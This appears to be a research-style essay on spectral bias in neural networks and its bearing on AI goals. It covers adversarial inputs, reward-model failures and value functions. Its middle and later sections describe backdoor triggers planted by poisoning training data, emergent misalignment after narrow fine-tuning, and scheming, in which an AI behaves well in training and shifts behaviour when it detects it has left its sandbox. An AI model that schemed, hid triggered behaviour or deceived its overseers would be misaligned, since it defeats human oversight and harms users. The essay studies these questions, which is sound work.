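A function can respond strongly to a tiny change in its input without having a high frequency, so a smooth classifier can still be vulnerable to adversarial images, even though these seem to show that classifiers are too sensitive. Suppose a classifier multiplies half of an image's 3,072 pixel values by +1 and the other half by −1, then answers according to the sign of the total. This total is linear, so it changes at a constant rate in any direction. Changing every pixel by 0.01 in the direction that raises the total increases it by 30.7, while random changes of the same size typically move it by only about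 0.55.

If the pixel values varied independently with a standard deviation of 0.25, the total for a typical image would be about 14 away from zero, so the chosen change would reverse the answer for nearly any image. Thousands of small responses add up, and the output crosses the boundary once. The output would have to reverse repeatedly over a short distance to be evidence of high frequency.

The flower experiment suggests another cause. Rahaman and colleagues' two networks agreed on the curve but disagreed elsewhere, because the data included no points from the rest of the plane. A small artificial change can likewise move a photograph outside the range of images seen in training, where the classifier's output is largely arbitrary. Real classifiers may also have some high-frequency components that make them vulnerable, but we cannot tell from an adversarial image alone which cause is responsible.

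Unusual text can have a similar effect. Gurnee and colleagues found character sequences, which they call "visual illusions", that disrupted the model's counting by interfering with particular attention heads.

### Memorised labels

Networks can also memorise completely random labels. Such labels contain high and low frequencies in roughly equal amounts, so a network that fits them has learned much high-frequency variation across its training points. This rules out the strongest version of the bias, in which networks cannot learn high frequencies at all, but is consistent with the weaker version, in which they learn high frequencies later than low ones.

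But a network can memorise random labels without being sensitive to small changes if the inputs are far apart. In Bhattamishra and colleagues' experiment, transformers memorised random labels for 1,000 random strings of 40 bits. Two such strings differ in 20 positions on average, and the closest pair among the 1,000 typically differs in about six. Fitting the labels therefore never required the output to change when a single bit flipped, which helps explain how the transformers could fit every label and still have low average sensitivity.

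### Trigger phrases

A backdoor is a behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular rare phrase, called the trigger. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data that included documents linking a trigger to meaningless output. About 250 of these documents were enough to create the backdoor at every model size, but 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents were 0.00016 per cent of the training text.

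The formula for a fixed kernel predicts something similar to the finding that the number of documents mattered rather than their share of the data. In that formula, the remaining error depends on the eigenvalue multiplied by the number of steps. If a training set doubles in size and the number of trigger documents stays the same, the eigenvalue roughly halves and the number of steps doubles, so the product stays about the same.

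The small number of documents also qualifies the earlier point that networks may miss rare exceptions because those exceptions add little to the loss. Each of these documents had a large effect on the loss, because the trigger changed hundreds of the tokens after it. A rare "not" that affects one decision gives a much weaker signal.

The evidence on how precisely models learn triggers is mixed. In Souly and colleagues' tests, phrases that looked similar to the trigger generally did not set off the behaviour. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes two other models in which prompts closely related to the trigger had no effect. But *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that alternative words also set off the behaviour in the models it examined, and that the trigger's position hardly mattered. Those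 models had learned a broader rule than the one in their training data, possibly because the data included too few near misses to penalise it.

A trigger rule has low average sensitivity, like the rule that detects one exact pattern, so it is not high-frequency in the way that parity is. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied how one such rule works inside a model with 8 billion parameters in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*. The model's developers had planted a harmless trigger of three Latin words (nine tokens) that makes the model continue English text in French.

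The trigger worked 98.9 per cent of the time with the words in their original order, at least 96 per cent of the time in four of the other five orders, and 70 per cent of the time in the exact reverse order. Mixing up the nine tokens across the words stopped it from working. Kulumba and colleagues conclude that early layers recognise each word, which requires its tokens to be in the right order, and then add the three signals. This resembles the AND rule more than parity, because each word pushes the output in the same direction, whereas in parity the effect of each bit reverses whenever another bit flips.

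*LLM Forensics* (2026) also found distinct internal features that respond to triggers of this kind in two models. Suppressing certain features stopped the change of language, and activating some of them caused it without the trigger. The trigger behaviour in these models is therefore a strong response to a few learned features. Although the distinction is very fine among all possible texts, it is coarse for the layers that receive those features.

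### What remains of the bias

Spectral bias limits what is easy to learn from a given representation. Gradient descent can quickly give two inputs different outputs if the network already represents them very differently, but if it represents them almost identically, training first has to separate their representations. How long this takes depends on how strong the necessary feature's signal is in the gradients, and that signal can be extremely weak, as in sparse parity.

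Stated this way, the bias could become impossible to refute, because a trained network tends to separate whatever it has learned to distinguish, so every learned distinction will look low-frequency in its final layers. To make a testable prediction, researchers have to measure the representation before they train the network on a new distinction. For example, they could record how far apart a language model places the two sentences in each of many pairs, then train it to respond differently to the two. If the bias holds, the closest pairs should take longest to learn, provided that all pairs are equally common and have equal weight in the loss.

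Large language models start such training with a representation already learned from vast amounts of text. A word such as "not" often changes what comes next, so representing it clearly helps a model predict that text. Separating two sentences helps much less when the difference between them seldom affected what followed.

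## Reward models, value functions and fine-tuned behaviour

The most direct evidence that spectral bias affects an AI system's objectives comes from value functions. Researchers traced a poor fit to the slow learning of high frequencies and improved it with Fourier features. Reward models for language often miss small errors in answers, and language models fine-tuned on one narrow fault often misbehave much more widely. Both results look like failures to learn fine distinctions, but the researchers who reported them explain them differently, so the link to spectral bias is only an analogy.

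### How a simple reward produces a complicated value function

As the maze with a thin wall showed, a simple reward can produce a value function that changes sharply. *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Dong, Luo and Ma, 2019) gives an example in which the state is a number between 0 and 1. Each step doubles the state and drops any whole-number part, so 0.3 becomes 0.6 and then 0.2. The agent earns a reward of 1 whenever the state is at least a half.

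In binary, doubling moves every digit one place to the left. The reward is the first digit, so the reward ten steps from now is the eleventh digit of the present state. As the state rises from 0 to 1, the first digit goes through one cycle and the eleventh goes through 1,024. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the reward ten steps ahead counts for 35 per cent as much as an immediate one. Each digit traces a square wave, and the value function is the discounted sum of these waves. Each wave has twice the frequency of the one before and is only 10 per cent smaller, so the value function varies a great deal over very short distances.

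The agent has a second action, which slightly reduces the reward and adds a tiny amount to the doubled state. This can turn a distant 0 into a 1 before that digit reaches the front. The best policy depends only on the digit in place H + 1, where H = 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of steps that matter. If γ is 0.9, the best action alternates across 2,048 equal intervals, and two states 1/2,048 apart always need opposite actions. If γ is 0.99, there are about 2.5 × 10³⁰ intervals.

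Dong and colleagues prove that even a policy earning 92 per cent of the best possible reward needs a number of stretches that grows exponentially with H, so a network of fixed depth would need exponentially many units to represent it. This argument is about capacity, and they do not attribute the problem to spectral bias. They also describe how planning can get round this limit. The rule for how the state changes is easy to learn, and an agent that uses it to look k steps ahead can multiply the number of stretches in its policy by 2ᵏ.

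### Slow learning in value functions

Yang, Ajay and Agrawal (2022), in *Overcoming the Spectral Bias of Neural Value Approximation*, do blame spectral bias for errors in learned value functions. In their test problem, the state is again a number between 0 and 1, the reward equals the state, and each of two actions changes the state according to a random zigzag line with ten bends. A network with four layers of 400 units, trained for 400 epochs, learned a value function that was much too smooth.

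The researchers tested whether bootstrapping, the usual way to learn values, caused the underfitting. In bootstrapping, the target for each state is the reward plus the discounted value that the network currently assigns to the next state, so errors can compound. The same network still underfitted when trained directly on the correct values. Tripling the number of layers did not help either, but training the original network for 2,000 epochs produced a good fit. The network could therefore represent the function but learned it slowly. With Fourier features, it fitted the function in 400 epochs.

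They also measured the frequencies in the correct value functions, averaged over many random problems. The share at high frequencies grew as the agent looked further ahead and as the discount factor rose from 0.1 to 0.99. An agent that gives more weight to distant rewards therefore has a harder function to learn. They overstate how much harder in their abstract, where they write that high frequencies take "exponentially more" training steps. The bound they cite for ReLU networks is a power of the frequency, as in the results for the circle and the sphere.

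The researchers then tried the method on eight simulated control tasks, most of them involving robots. They replaced the first layer with sine waves with learnable frequencies. The new networks did better on the complex tasks and about equally well on the simpler ones. On a task in which a four-legged robot has to run, they matched the ordinary network's performance with a sixth as many updates, which cut training time by 32 per cent.

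Part of this gain may come from stability rather than from learning high frequencies. In bootstrapping, a correction to one state's value also shifts the values of similar states, including the states that supply its target. Yang and colleagues cite a theorem that guarantees convergence if this spill-over is small enough. If all combinations of state and action are equally common, the kernel values between one combination and all the others must add up to at most (1 − γ)/(1 + γ) of its kernel value with itself. That is 0.5 per cent when γ is 0.99. Training can converge without meeting this condition, and developers usually keep it stable by computing the targets from a delayed copy of the network. Without the delayed copy, ordinary networks failed on every task, while the Fourier networks lost only a little performance on seven of the eight.

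Li and Pathak (2021), in *Functional Regularization for Reinforcement Learning via Learned Fourier Features*, used almost the same design for the opposite purpose, to make the network smoother. They argue that bootstrapped targets contain high-frequency noise, which ordinary ReLU networks learn too readily, so they started their Fourier features at low frequencies. In a small grid world with noise added to the correct values, an ordinary network fitted the noise, while theirs recovered the correct values almost perfectly. On simulated robots, they report moderate gains when the network receives measurements of the robot's state and dramatic gains when it receives images. They also report that favouring high frequencies worked better on some tasks.

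Yang and colleagues disagree with this diagnosis and believe the main problem is underfitting a real signal. Both teams improved results on the same suite of robot tasks, so those improvements cannot show which team is right. The test problem is better evidence because the researchers knew the correct values and could rule out bootstrapping and depth as causes. However, it has only one dimension, and its remedy of longer training does not always work on other tasks. On the four-legged running task, making more updates per new observation caused the ordinary network to fail.

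A blurred value function makes an agent misjudge which states lead to reward, but it does not change the reward itself. In the maze, the agent might rate the position behind the wall almost as highly as the one next to the exit.

### Right answers and nearly right ones

A reward model has to score the better of two answers higher, even if they differ by only one word. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests this ability. In one example, a correct answer says that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and a wrong one says "entanglement" instead. A reward model scored them 4.48 and 4.47, which implies a 50.2 per cent chance that people would prefer the correct answer. A longer version of the wrong answer scored 4.66.

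RM-Bench has 1,327 prompts on general knowledge, mathematics, code and safety. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote most of the answers. For general knowledge, the researchers had it insert factual errors into correct answers. For mathematics and code, they sampled many answers and picked one that passed an automatic check and one that failed. For safety, one answer usually refuses the request and the other complies, which is a large difference. Therefore, only some of the answer pairs differ by a few words.

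Each answer comes in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting such as headings and lists. The correct answer has the more elaborate style in Easy comparisons, the same style as the wrong answer in Normal ones, and the less elaborate style in Hard ones. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which each reward model preferred the correct answer, where chance is 50%.

| Reward model | Year | Easy | Normal | Hard |
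|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward, Llama 3.1 8B | 2024 | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 2025 | 90.3 | 78.0 | 54.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 8B | 2025 | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 2025 | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 |
| The same, with extra relabelled pairs | 2025 | 97.6 | 96.9 | 93.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B, older Skywork data | 2026 | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 |
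| The same, with the data reweighted | 2026 | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 |

The model in the first row had the best average in the original tests, but on Hard comparisons it was right on only 28.4 per cent of the mathematics pairs and 30.7 per cent of the code pairs. A chatbot trained on its scores would often have received a higher reward for a well-formatted wrong answer than for a plain correct one.

### Style, labels and better data

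In the RM-Bench paper, Liu and colleagues blame a preference for style over substance. The training data encourage this preference. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) note that people chose the longer answer in 56 to 63 per cent of pairs across public datasets. They also report that reward models turn this mild imbalance into a strong link between length and score. They attribute the bias to the data and the learning process together, and do not mention spectral bias.

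To reduce the bias, they estimated how giving more weight to each of 74,508 training pairs would change the model's loss on Easy, Normal and Hard comparisons. They then chose a weight for every pair and retrained the model. Accuracy rose by 14 percentage points on Hard comparisons, fell by the same amount on Easy ones and hardly changed on Normal ones. The new weights reduced the model's bias towards elaborate answers but did not make it better at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones.

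A preference for style can explain the gap between Easy and Hard, but not the mistakes on pairs whose styles match. In one run, before reweighting, the Gemma model was right on 60.7 per cent of matched mathematics pairs and 51.8 per cent of matched code pairs. Spectral bias might explain the mistakes on these pairs if the model represents the two answers too similarly to score them differently. Other possible explanations are that the model cannot work out whether the code runs, or that the preferences in its training pairs rarely depended on correctness.

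Better data removed most of these errors. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, trained their models on 26 million pairs with the standard loss. People labelled a small set using search engines and other tools, and language models used those labels as examples when judging many more pairs. The new model based on Llama 3.1 8B scored 95.0 per cent on Normal comparisons, up from 74.7 per cent for Skywork's 2024 reward model, which had the same base model. A network of this size, trained by gradient descent on this loss, could therefore learn the distinctions.

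More training alone does not account for the improvement. When the Skywork team added 12 million uncurated pairs, the model was no better than the one they had started from. Adding curated pairs kept improving it, and so did adding discarded pairs after the team had swapped the preferred and rejected answers. The base model also mattered. With the same data, the model built on Qwen3 8B scored 70.1 per cent on Hard comparisons, while the one built on Llama 3.1 8B scored 86.5 per cent. This would fit the idea that the starting representation determines which distinctions are easy to learn, but the team did not measure those representations.

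The benefit of swapping labels suggests another explanation, that many labels are wrong or disputed. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) cites agreement between annotators of only about 63 per cent on one widely used dataset. If every pair had a right answer and annotators made independent mistakes, each would be right about three-quarters of the time. Random errors at that rate would shrink the difference in scores without reversing it. Systematic errors are worse. If annotators overlook a wrong word and pick the longer answer, collecting more of their labels will teach the model to prefer length. Some disagreement also reflects differences in what people want, which no single score can represent.

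Training a reward model not to favour long answers can make it favour short ones too much. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. An older model favoured long answers, but several newer ones, trained on data curated to remove that preference, sometimes scored a concise wrong answer higher than a wordy correct one. The models' accuracy also fell by an average of 22.6 per cent when the correct answer began with an expression of doubt such as "I'm not entirely sure". Removing a single direction from the model's last layer reduced these biases, but it did not work well for sycophancy, the tendency to reward agreement with the user, which the researchers think is more entangled with real signs of quality.

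### Newer tests of reward models

Reward models still miss some fine distinctions, despite high scores on RM-Bench. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test on which models score about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench. The best Skywork-Reward-V2 model scored 67.8 on the part that checks whether an answer follows a precise instruction in the prompt, compared with 97.3 on safety.

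*RMGAP* (2026) tests whether reward models can adapt to different preferences about style when correctness is held equal. The best of 24 models chose the intended answer in 69.97 per cent of pairs. Among models that output a single number, the best score on reasoning prompts was 65.85 per cent, about 7 points below that model's scores on chat and safety. The paper suggests that derivations and explanations of code leave less room for stylistic variation, so the differences are subtler. This explanation is close to the idea behind spectral bias, but the experiment did not test it. *Open Rubric System* (2026) reports that some reward models still score above 90 per cent on Easy pairs but below 50 per cent on Hard ones.

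These tests use only finished models, so they cannot show whether pairs with more similar representations take longer to learn, as spectral bias predicts. It is also unclear how much reward models' errors affect the chatbots trained on them. RM-Bench compared four reward models with the chatbots trained on them and found a correlation of 0.55 between the reward models' accuracy on the benchmark and the chatbots' performance on other tasks, against 0.21 for the older RewardBench. The evidence for even this moderate correlation is weak (p = 0.07) because the comparison included so few models.

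### A narrow fault that spreads

Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller dataset. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a safety-trained model on insecure code, and it then gave harmful answers to unrelated prompts such as "I am bored", an effect called emergent misalignment (described in Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, 2026). According to *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, experts surveyed before the result came out had not expected it.

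Later researchers reproduced the effect with other narrow faults. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7 per cent. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* describes the effect in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters. The effect also appears when fine-tuning trains only a single rank-1 adapter, one of the smallest adjustments possible.

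Suppose the training data consist entirely of bad financial advice. "Give bad advice" and "give bad advice about money" then fit the data equally well, just as "reach a door" and "reach something red" did in the maze with red doors. The loss therefore doesn't explain why training so often arrives at the broad rule. Zhang and colleagues cite Soligo and colleagues (2026), who found the general solution much easier to reach than the narrow one, by measures of efficiency and stability.

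Zhang and colleagues tested whether changing the learning-rate schedule could lead a model to learn the narrow rule. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice, using 29 schedules according to the conference abstract of *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*. They then looked for pairs of runs in which the one with lower training loss also had better general behaviour. The few apparent cases shrank towards nothing as they tested the models on more questions. In most of their experiments, across several datasets and models, runs with lower loss on the narrow data were more misaligned elsewhere. But the model was never rewarded for behaving well outside finance, so this search could not show how hard the narrow rule would be to learn with suitable data.

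### Why the fault might spread

One possible reason comes from the kernel. In the earlier example, the inputs A and B are similar, with a kernel of 0.9 between them. Suppose A is a question about money, B is a question about health, and the output measures how bad the advice is, starting from 0. Training A to 1 without including B leaves B at 0.9. If the data also include good advice for B, the first step still moves A to 0.5 and B to 0.45, and separating the two takes 59 steps, as before. The narrow rule, giving bad advice only about money, therefore needs extra data and takes longer to learn. These numbers illustrate the mechanism and do not come from a language model.

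Some measurements fit this account. Zhang and colleagues found that fine-tuning shifted the model's internal activity in similar directions for the training questions and for unrelated test questions. The shifts were more alike when the model's representations of the questions overlapped before fine-tuning. *Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment Through the Lens of Data-Mediated Transfer* also reports that misalignment spreads more readily between prompts that share an underlying structure. Neither paper attributes its findings to spectral bias, though both describe the kind of spill-over that causes it.

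*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) proposes a more specific cause. The model already has a small set of internal directions associated with a harmful character, and four unrelated kinds of bad data all use them. Removing these directions from the model's activity throughout fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7 per cent to zero, but removing them from the weight updates left it at 26.6 per cent. The simple kernel explanation does not predict that difference. Adding the directions to a model that had not been fine-tuned on bad data raised its rate of misaligned answers to as much as 45.4 per cent.

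The same paper describes a control from the original study, in which the researchers presented the same insecure code as material for a security course. Only the request around the code had changed, but the broad misalignment largely disappeared. The change in context evidently affected what the model learned, which is hard to reconcile with a general inability to learn fine distinctions.

Forgetting may also contribute, because fine-tuning on any new material can weaken earlier safety training. Zhang and colleagues built two datasets from chemistry questions on a public forum, one with the most upvoted answers and one with the most downvoted. Fine-tuning on either dataset caused some broad misalignment, although the downvoted answers caused more. If good answers also cause some misalignment, generalisation from bad answers cannot fully explain it.

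The size of the effect is uncertain too. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes earlier work in which the measured rate changed substantially depending on the judge or threshold used to score the same answers. The paper also calls the reason for the broad generalisation "contested". *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples at first seemed to remove the misalignment almost immediately, but this was largely due to a difference in response length. With lengths equalised, the models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

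### A broad rule is not necessarily a smooth one

The breadth of a change in behaviour is distinct from its frequency. Breadth is the share of prompts the change affects, while frequency depends on how often the change differs between similar prompts. The rule "give bad advice whenever the question has an odd number of words" affects about half of all prompts, far more than a rule about money would. It also has a very high frequency, because adding one word to a question always changes whether the rule applies.

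If fine-tuning made every answer equally bad, the change would be constant and have no high-frequency part. The narrow rule would need a boundary around finance, so in that case the broad rule would be smoother. But actual emergent misalignment is uneven. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, harmlessness scores ranged from 73 to 99 depending on the question. A change that varies from question to question could have a higher frequency than one confined to a single well-defined topic.

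Average sensitivity does not show that the broad rule is easier to learn either. If prompts were strings of n bits and 1 per cent of them concerned money, a rule that misbehaved on exactly those prompts would have an average sensitivity of at most 0.02n. This is close to the value for a constant rule, which is zero, and a broad rule that misbehaved unevenly across prompts could easily exceed it. The broad rule may still be easier to learn because the model already has an internal direction for bad advice in general and would have to build a separate one for bad advice about money.

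## Does the bias limit which objectives an AI can be given?

Spectral bias can distort reward models and value functions directly, but training supplies no correct values for a system's own goal. An argument that spectral bias limits which goals an AI can acquire needs four steps:

1. Gradient descent fits the components of a target that are smooth in the network's own representation before those that vary rapidly.
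2. Some objectives depend on components that vary rapidly in that representation.
3. Training ends before the network has fitted those components, or a smoother rule scores just as well.
4. The system's learned objective therefore lacks the same components.

If every step of the argument is correct, an AI trained towards an objective that depends on fine distinctions will pursue a coarser version of that objective.

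Only parts of this argument appear in published work. The second and fourth steps, and the chain as a whole, are a reconstruction. Many experiments support the first step, and good evidence supports the third where the target is an ordinary function. AISafety.info, a website that explains AI safety to newcomers, gives a general form of the inference, but for behaviour rather than goals. It says that if we can tell that a behaviour is high-frequency, we can have some confidence that networks will fail to learn it by default. There is little discussion elsewhere. The *Spectral Bias (ML)* page on the Alignment Forum, where AI safety researchers post their work, is a stub that lists a single post.

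### A similar argument from another theory

The closest published argument does not mention frequency. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, start from singular learning theory, which describes how Bayesian inference chooses among the parameter settings of a model such as a neural network. Each candidate solution has an average loss ℓ and a complexity λ. The complexity is low if many nearby parameter settings work almost as well. After n examples, and leaving out smaller terms, the theory favours the solution with the lowest value of

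nℓ + λ ln n

The first term grows faster than the second, so with enough data the theory favours the more accurate solution. Before that point, it can favour a simpler, less accurate one. Suppose that handling a rare exception lowers the average loss by 0.001 and raises λ by 10. The theory then favours the rule without the exception until there are about 117,000 examples. If the exception occurs once in a thousand examples, it will have appeared about 117 times by then.

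Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues apply this to human values, which involve many special cases and subtle moral distinctions. A shortcut that meets the developers' specification on most inputs may need far fewer effective parameters than the full set of values. Training could reach the shortcut, and perhaps stay there, even if the intended behaviour fits the data best. This argument covers much of the third and fourth steps.

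The theory concerns Bayesian inference, and gradient descent may behave differently. The evidence cited for their similarity is a study of transformers on a regression task, in which training first approached a simple solution and later moved to a more complex one. The simple solution generalised, while the complex one had memorised the training data, so the early preference for simplicity helped.

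Complexity in this sense also differs from frequency. The two probably overlap for transformers, since Hahn and Rofin showed that highly sensitive functions have narrow minima. But a rare exception can take many parameters to represent and still have very low average sensitivity, like the rule that picks out one string in 1,024.

### Which objectives are high-frequency for a model?

The first step tends to hold, but it has exceptions. The second depends on whether the model represents two situations almost identically when the objective requires treating them differently, not on whether the objective looks intricate to a person.

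It is hard to say which objectives meet this condition. A commenter on AISafety.info's article doubts that anyone can build up high-level concepts from low-frequency parts and then judge whether the result is low-frequency. This doubt is reasonable, because we can work out the average sensitivity of a rule on ten bits by hand, but we have no comparable calculation for honesty or fairness.

The second step is a conjecture until someone measures how far apart a given model places pairs such as "she agreed to the operation" and "she agreed to discuss the operation". Such a measurement would give an answer for only one objective and one model.

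Large language models probably represent most familiar moral distinctions clearly, because distinctions such as the one between a murder and an accident affect so much of what people write. Models are more likely to blur distinctions that rarely affect what people write, such as the difference between a true report and a false one that would pass every check its readers can make.

Developers can often get a network to learn a distinction it would otherwise miss, for example by adding examples of it to the training data, but only if they know about the distinction. If nobody has thought of an exception, the data may contain no case in which it matters.

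### Chess and the sensitivity of plans

A network's goal can include a fine distinction that its behaviour lacks. For example, a chess program that is trying to win might face a position where White's queen and rook stand one behind the other on an open file. Black's king is on its home row behind three unmoved pawns, and only a rook defends that row. White moves the queen to the king's row with check. Black's rook has to take the queen, and White's rook takes that rook with checkmate, because Black's own pawns block the king's escape. If any one of those pawns had moved up a square, the king could escape through the gap, and White would have given up a queen for a rook.

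The best move depends on the position of one pawn, but the goal is the same in both positions. That goal is a very simple function of the result, ranking a win above a draw and a draw above a loss. A program that looks a few moves ahead will find the sacrifice in one position and reject it in the other, even if it has learned nothing about pawns on that row. But a network that chooses its move in a single pass must have learned the difference in training.

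A smooth goal can therefore produce very sensitive behaviour in a system that plans. This also means that we cannot infer a system's goal from its mistakes. A network that sacrifices its queen in both positions still has the goal of winning, in the ordinary sense, but it has misjudged one of them because it lacks the skill to tell them apart.

One objection is that trained networks may not keep goals and skills separate. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, defend what they call goal reductionism, the view that a trained network is a collection of learned reactions to different contexts and that its "goal" is a summary of a pattern in its behaviour. They argue that gradient descent is unlikely to build a separate component for goals. A system that could serve any goal would have to keep information that is useless for its present one, and engineers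 usually get better results by training a whole network for a task than by assembling reusable parts.

If goals are only patterns in behaviour, the fourth step is true by definition, because a system that treats two cases alike in every circumstance has no goal that distinguishes them. Belrose and Pope use an example from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Frogs snap at flies, but in a frog's surroundings nearly every small black dot is a fly, so natural selection cannot favour frogs that aim at flies over frogs that aim at dots. Fodor thought this was a problem for the theory of natural selection, but Belrose and Pope think there is no precise fact about what the frog is aiming at. The agent that learned to reach red doors is in the same position, and on their view the only real question is what it would do if a door were blue.

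The fourth step is therefore most plausible for systems that react without planning, and least plausible for those that search for ways to reach a goal they represent. Language models that reason at length before acting do some of both. Their plans can depend on details that no single pass would detect, but learned reactions still affect which plans they consider and how they evaluate them.

### An objective that depends on a hash

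An objective that is very far from smooth would be to make paperclips if the hash of the latest message is even and staples if it is odd. A hash function turns any message into a number of fixed length, and a good one scrambles the message so thoroughly that changing one character changes about half of the number's binary digits. Each single-bit change to the message therefore has a roughly even chance of switching which product the AI should make. For a 400-bit message, the average sensitivity is about 200.

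A network that had to learn this from examples and answer in one pass would almost certainly fail. It could memorise which training messages called for staples, but on new messages it would do no better than guessing. Knowing the answers for similar messages would not help, and the hash leaves no simple statistical pattern for gradient descent to follow. Even for a short message, SHA-256, a widely used hash function, needs 600 additions of 32-bit numbers as well as other operations, and most of these steps depend on earlier results.

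The same objective is easy for a system that can run a program to compute the hash and then act on its last binary digit. Once the hash is an input, the rule depends on a single bit and is as simple as FIRST. A model without tools could in principle write out the calculation, as with parity, but a mistake in any of the 600 additions would make the answer unreliable.

How the AI gets its objective matters as much as what it can compute. Someone can state this objective in one sentence, and a system that follows instructions can adopt it at once. If developers instead only rewarded the right product after each message, even a system with a hash program would have to think of using it, and the rewards would give no clue to do so until it had. Sparse parity is hard to learn for much the same reason, though its gradient does contain a weak clue.

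Spectral bias thus restricts what a network can learn from examples in a given representation, but it has much less effect on which objectives a capable system can understand and act on when someone describes them.

### The orthogonality thesis

This question bears on the orthogonality thesis. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) defines intelligence roughly as skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, and holds that an agent's intelligence puts almost no limit, in principle, on its final goals, the things it wants for their own sake. On this view, a superintelligent system might care only about counting the grains of sand on a beach.

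Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is about which agents are possible, and he adds in a footnote that it does not imply that giving a superintelligent agent an arbitrary goal would be easy in practice. The thesis would still hold if gradient descent could never instil a goal that depended on a hash, because that would limit only one way of building agents. An engineer might build the same agent by another method, or someone might tell it what to pursue.

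Bostrom discusses a preference similar to the one in the hash example. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures normally, except that he is indifferent to any that fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over a mild ache on any other day. Parfit considered this irrational, but Bostrom argues that the man could still plan superbly, so the preference does not make him unintelligent. Caring whether a hash is even is no stranger, although a hash takes more work to compute than the day of the week.

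The thesis allows some weak constraints, and one of them applies here. Bostrom notes that for an agent to have a goal, the goal may need to be integrated with the way the agent makes decisions, which takes memory and processing power. A system that could not compute hashes could not act on the hash objective, and it would be odd to say it had that objective. But this constraint rules out a goal only for agents too limited to pursue it, and it loosens as agents become more capable.

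Bostrom also expects it to be easier to create an AI with a simple goal, such as calculating digits of pi, than one with human-like values. "Simple" here means easy to specify, and a goal can be easy to specify without being smooth. For example, a short program can calculate the digits of pi, but the sequence of digits looks random.

An agent might simplify its own objective after training. Bostrom lists the resources needed to store final goals among the reasons an agent could have for changing them. If part of a goal takes many resources to keep and is very unlikely to matter, the agent does better by its current goals to drop that part. It would drop rare exceptions first, whether their frequency is high or low in the sense used for spectral bias.

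### Inductive biases in the debate about scheming

The most prominent dispute about inductive biases and AI goals concerns scheming, in which an AI performs well in training so that it can gain power later. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) puts the chance of scheming at about 25 per cent if developers use baseline methods to train goal-directed AIs that are sophisticated enough to scheme.

Carlsmith considers two arguments for expecting training to produce schemers, neither of which relies on frequency. The counting argument is that a very wide range of long-term goals would give an AI a reason to do well in training as a route to power, whereas an AI that does well for other reasons needs a fairly specific goal. Since there are more ways to be a schemer, we should take the possibility seriously unless we know that training avoids it. The simplicity argument is that a schemer can have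 almost any goal, including a very simple one, so a bias towards simplicity would favour schemers. Carlsmith finds this less persuasive than the counting argument, partly because the benefits of a simpler goal seem "quite small". Schemers also have the disadvantage of needing to do extra reasoning, such as working out whether the time has come to act.

Belrose and Pope reject both, because an argument of the same form would imply that networks never generalise. In one experiment, a network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples out of 100 million possible problems, even though almost all the functions that fit those examples give wrong answers to most of the other problems. Networks can also learn functions that don't generalise. Other researchers have deliberately trained networks that fit their training data perfectly but do no better than chance on anything else. Counting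 the possible solutions is therefore not a way to tell which one gradient descent will find.

This is a good reason to distrust simple counting, but it does not settle whether training avoids schemers. The addition result shows that gradient descent is biased toward some kinds of rule, and a schemer might follow a rule of that kind, because it pursues the same goal throughout, while an overfitted network fits its training data and behaves arbitrarily elsewhere. Addition also has an exact, compact rule, so learning it is weaker evidence about objectives with many exceptions, where the intended rule may be more complicated than the alternatives.

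Belrose and Pope argue that spectral bias counts against scheming, because a schemer has to change its behaviour dramatically when subtle cues indicate that it has left its sandbox (an isolated test environment) and could escape. Among their other reasons is that scheming seems to need long chains of if-then reasoning, which would be hard to implement if deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones. Overall, they put the chance that scheming will emerge spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less.

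The frequency argument is weaker than it looks. Cues that seem subtle to us may be easy to distinguish in a model's internal representation, as trigger phrases are in some models that have learned them. The network also may not have to learn the change of behaviour as a separate rule. If an AI has one constant goal and works out by reasoning when to act on it openly, the sudden change follows from its plan, just as a chess player's queen sacrifice follows from wanting to win.

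The argument has some force when applied to a system that reacts without planning. Such a system would need to learn a rule for behaving well in one setting and badly in another, even though training never rewards the bad behaviour. If it extended its training behaviour smoothly, it would behave well in both settings.

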